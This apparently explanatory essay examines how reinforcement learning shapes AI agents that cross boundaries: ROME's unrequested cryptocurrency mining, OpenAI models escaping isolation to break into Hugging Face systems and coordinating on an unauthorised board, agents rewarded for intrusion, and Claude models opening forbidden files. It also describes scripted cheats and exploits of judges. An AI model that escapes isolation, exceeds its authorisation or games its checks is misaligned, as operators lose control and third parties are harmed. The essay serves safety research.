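The sandbox's weakness is that it works only if its boundary has no gaps. A blocked attempt wastes at most one command, so training does little to discourage further attempts, as with an action filter that carries no penalty. More attempts also make a breach more likely. If one attempt in 100,000 gets through, a million attempts produce about ten breaches. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million gets through would take about three million attempts without a breach.

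In this case a separate barrier, the firewall, raised alerts after the agent had already acted, and the team at first misread them.

### Side effect or earlier habit

The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action helps to achieve a goal, while a side effect need not. The team doesn't explain how mining could help an agent pass a software test.

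If mining didn't help the agent pass its tasks, the reward didn't systematically encourage it. Suppose 10% of attempts include an irrelevant command, and half pass whether they include it or not. In the simplest form of this training, each pass with the command makes it more likely, and each pass without it makes it less likely. These effects cancel on average, so the command becomes more or less common only by chance. Reinforcement learning can therefore explain why training didn't remove the behaviour, but not where it came from.

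The behaviour may have come from earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, ROME was trained on about a million code repositories and 300 billion tokens of recorded behaviour, mostly from stronger models such as Claude and a larger Qwen model. Public code includes cryptocurrency-mining software and tools for remote connections, so ROME could occasionally have produced such commands from the start of reinforcement learning.

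ROME may not have been the agent involved. The team describes the incident in its section on preparing data, where it also explains that it ran several different language models to record example attempts. But the same passage refers to reinforcement learning records and attributes the actions to that stage, so ROME probably took them.

The tasks may also have led to the mining without requiring it. Some concern system administration, and an agent investigating an overloaded server might start a mining program to reproduce the problem.

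Data that the team could have collected would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The reward encouraged the actions | They become more common during training, and attempts that include them pass more often |
| ROME had the habit already | The version from before reinforcement learning does the same at a similar rate |
| Another model took the actions | They appear in that model's recorded attempts but not in ROME's |
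| Certain tasks or packages led to them | They cluster in those tasks, whichever model attempts them |

The violations reportedly had no clear pattern in time. This is the only evidence on whether they rose steadily, and it counts slightly against it, but we can't be sure without the number of attempts per day.

### Rising rates in an OpenAI training run

OpenAI has since published rates of this kind for another incident. In July 2026, its models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the behaviour to training. OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that agents probed systems outside the bounds of their tasks more often as the run went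 on.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives examples of agents being rewarded for unauthorised actions. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools didn't allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

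These cases show that training can reward an agent for crossing a boundary, and the rising rate is consistent with this. The evidence is indirect, because OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run in which such actions earned no reward. It also doesn't transfer directly to ROME, because breaking into a hidden library helps an agent that has to copy the library, but mining doesn't help an agent pass a software test.

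Task difficulty also mattered. The 898 tasks in the cybersecurity tests included 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The ROME team had selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning, which should have left few impossible ones.

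Detection was also slow. A team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. The investigation that uncovered the break-in began on 19 July. OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation and more computing power for monitoring its agents' reasoning.

### Rewards that check how the agent did the task

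A direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the agent's conduct as well as the result. *Signed RL Environments* (Bravish Ghosh, 2026) does this with a record that the agent can't alter. A program signs every command before it runs, and a checkpoint records every outgoing request without forwarding it. In tasks with forbidden files, a sensor also signs each attempt to open one. After the episode, a checker with no network connection reads only the signed record and the final state. It scores each requirement 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 only if every score is 1.

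Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs two honest solutions, which must earn a reward of 1, and a set of scripted cheats, which must earn a reward of 0. The released tasks have 40 different cheats, such as faking a test result or sending out a secret in coded form. This process exposed gaps, including a cheat that wrote a secret backwards into a file and at first earned full reward.

In the main experiment, three Claude models had to replace a leaked password-like key without opening certain files that held other services' secrets. Each model made eight attempts. A second version of the task repeated the rule at the point where agents tended to break it and added that filtering a search's output didn't make the search acceptable.

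| Model | Opened a forbidden file, original task | Opened a forbidden file, rule repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The agents usually broke the rule while carefully checking for leftover copies of the leaked key. They searched the whole project, which meant opening the forbidden file too. A reward based on the final state would not have detected the violation. The improvement is large, but 24 attempts without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 12%.

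Nobody has yet trained an agent on these rewards, so the experiment tests the measurement and not its effect on learning. Ghosh warns that an agent trained against the checker may find gaps that ordinary attempts don't. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an agent that can't complete the task also earns 0 whether or not it commits a violation, so the reward doesn't discourage violations on the kind of task that dominated OpenAI's message board. A separate cost, as in a CMDP, would still penalise violations in failed attempts.

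### Adding a safety score to the reward

Dongrui Liu, Jing Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, did train an agent with a reward for safety. A second language model reads the agent's commands and their results and gives a safety score S. The task itself gives a score U for usefulness. The reward depends on the type of task:

- **Ordinary task:** U
- **Harmful request from the user:** S
- **Ordinary task with an attack hidden in the environment:** 0.25 × U × S + 0.25 × S + 0.5 × U

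If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that completes an attacked task earns 1 if it acts safely and 0.5 if it doesn't. An agent that stays safe but fails the task earns 0.25. The weights are fixed, so they don't adjust to enforce a limit on harm as a Lagrange multiplier would. Suppose a safe approach succeeds 10% of the time and an unsafe one 80%. The safe approach earns 0.325 on average and the unsafe one 0.4, so training favours the unsafe one.

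The agent, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, made eight attempts at each task. The 15,222 tasks ran in simple simulated environments, where a dangerous command had no real effect. The researchers had to exclude attempts with garbled commands from training, because the agent might otherwise have learned to earn safety points by producing commands that did nothing.

The table compares this training with imitation of safe examples. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the first two columns of results. The last two show the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed in two tests.

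| Training | Harm score on harmful requests | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 49.4 |
| Imitation | 20.3 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 65.0 | 80.5 | 19.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 18.0 | 46.8 | 53.0 | 22.8 |

The combination gave the lowest harm score and restored some of the usefulness that the agent had lost through imitation. But attacks succeeded twice as often as with imitation alone, and the agent still completed fewer than half as many AgentDyn tasks as before any training. Liu, Shao and colleagues saved the agent every 50 steps and reported the best version, which may overstate the results.

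The safety score is also only as reliable as the judge model that assigns it. The 4-billion-parameter judge classified 72.4% of cases correctly on the researchers' own test of recorded agent behaviour. An agent that makes many attempts can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the Road Runner learner exploited those of its Blocker.

These tests measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests and resists attacks, but ROME's developers reported that it took unrequested harmful actions during tasks. For ordinary tasks, the AgentDoG reward is U alone, so an agent that also mined cryptocurrency would lose no reward as long as it finished the task.
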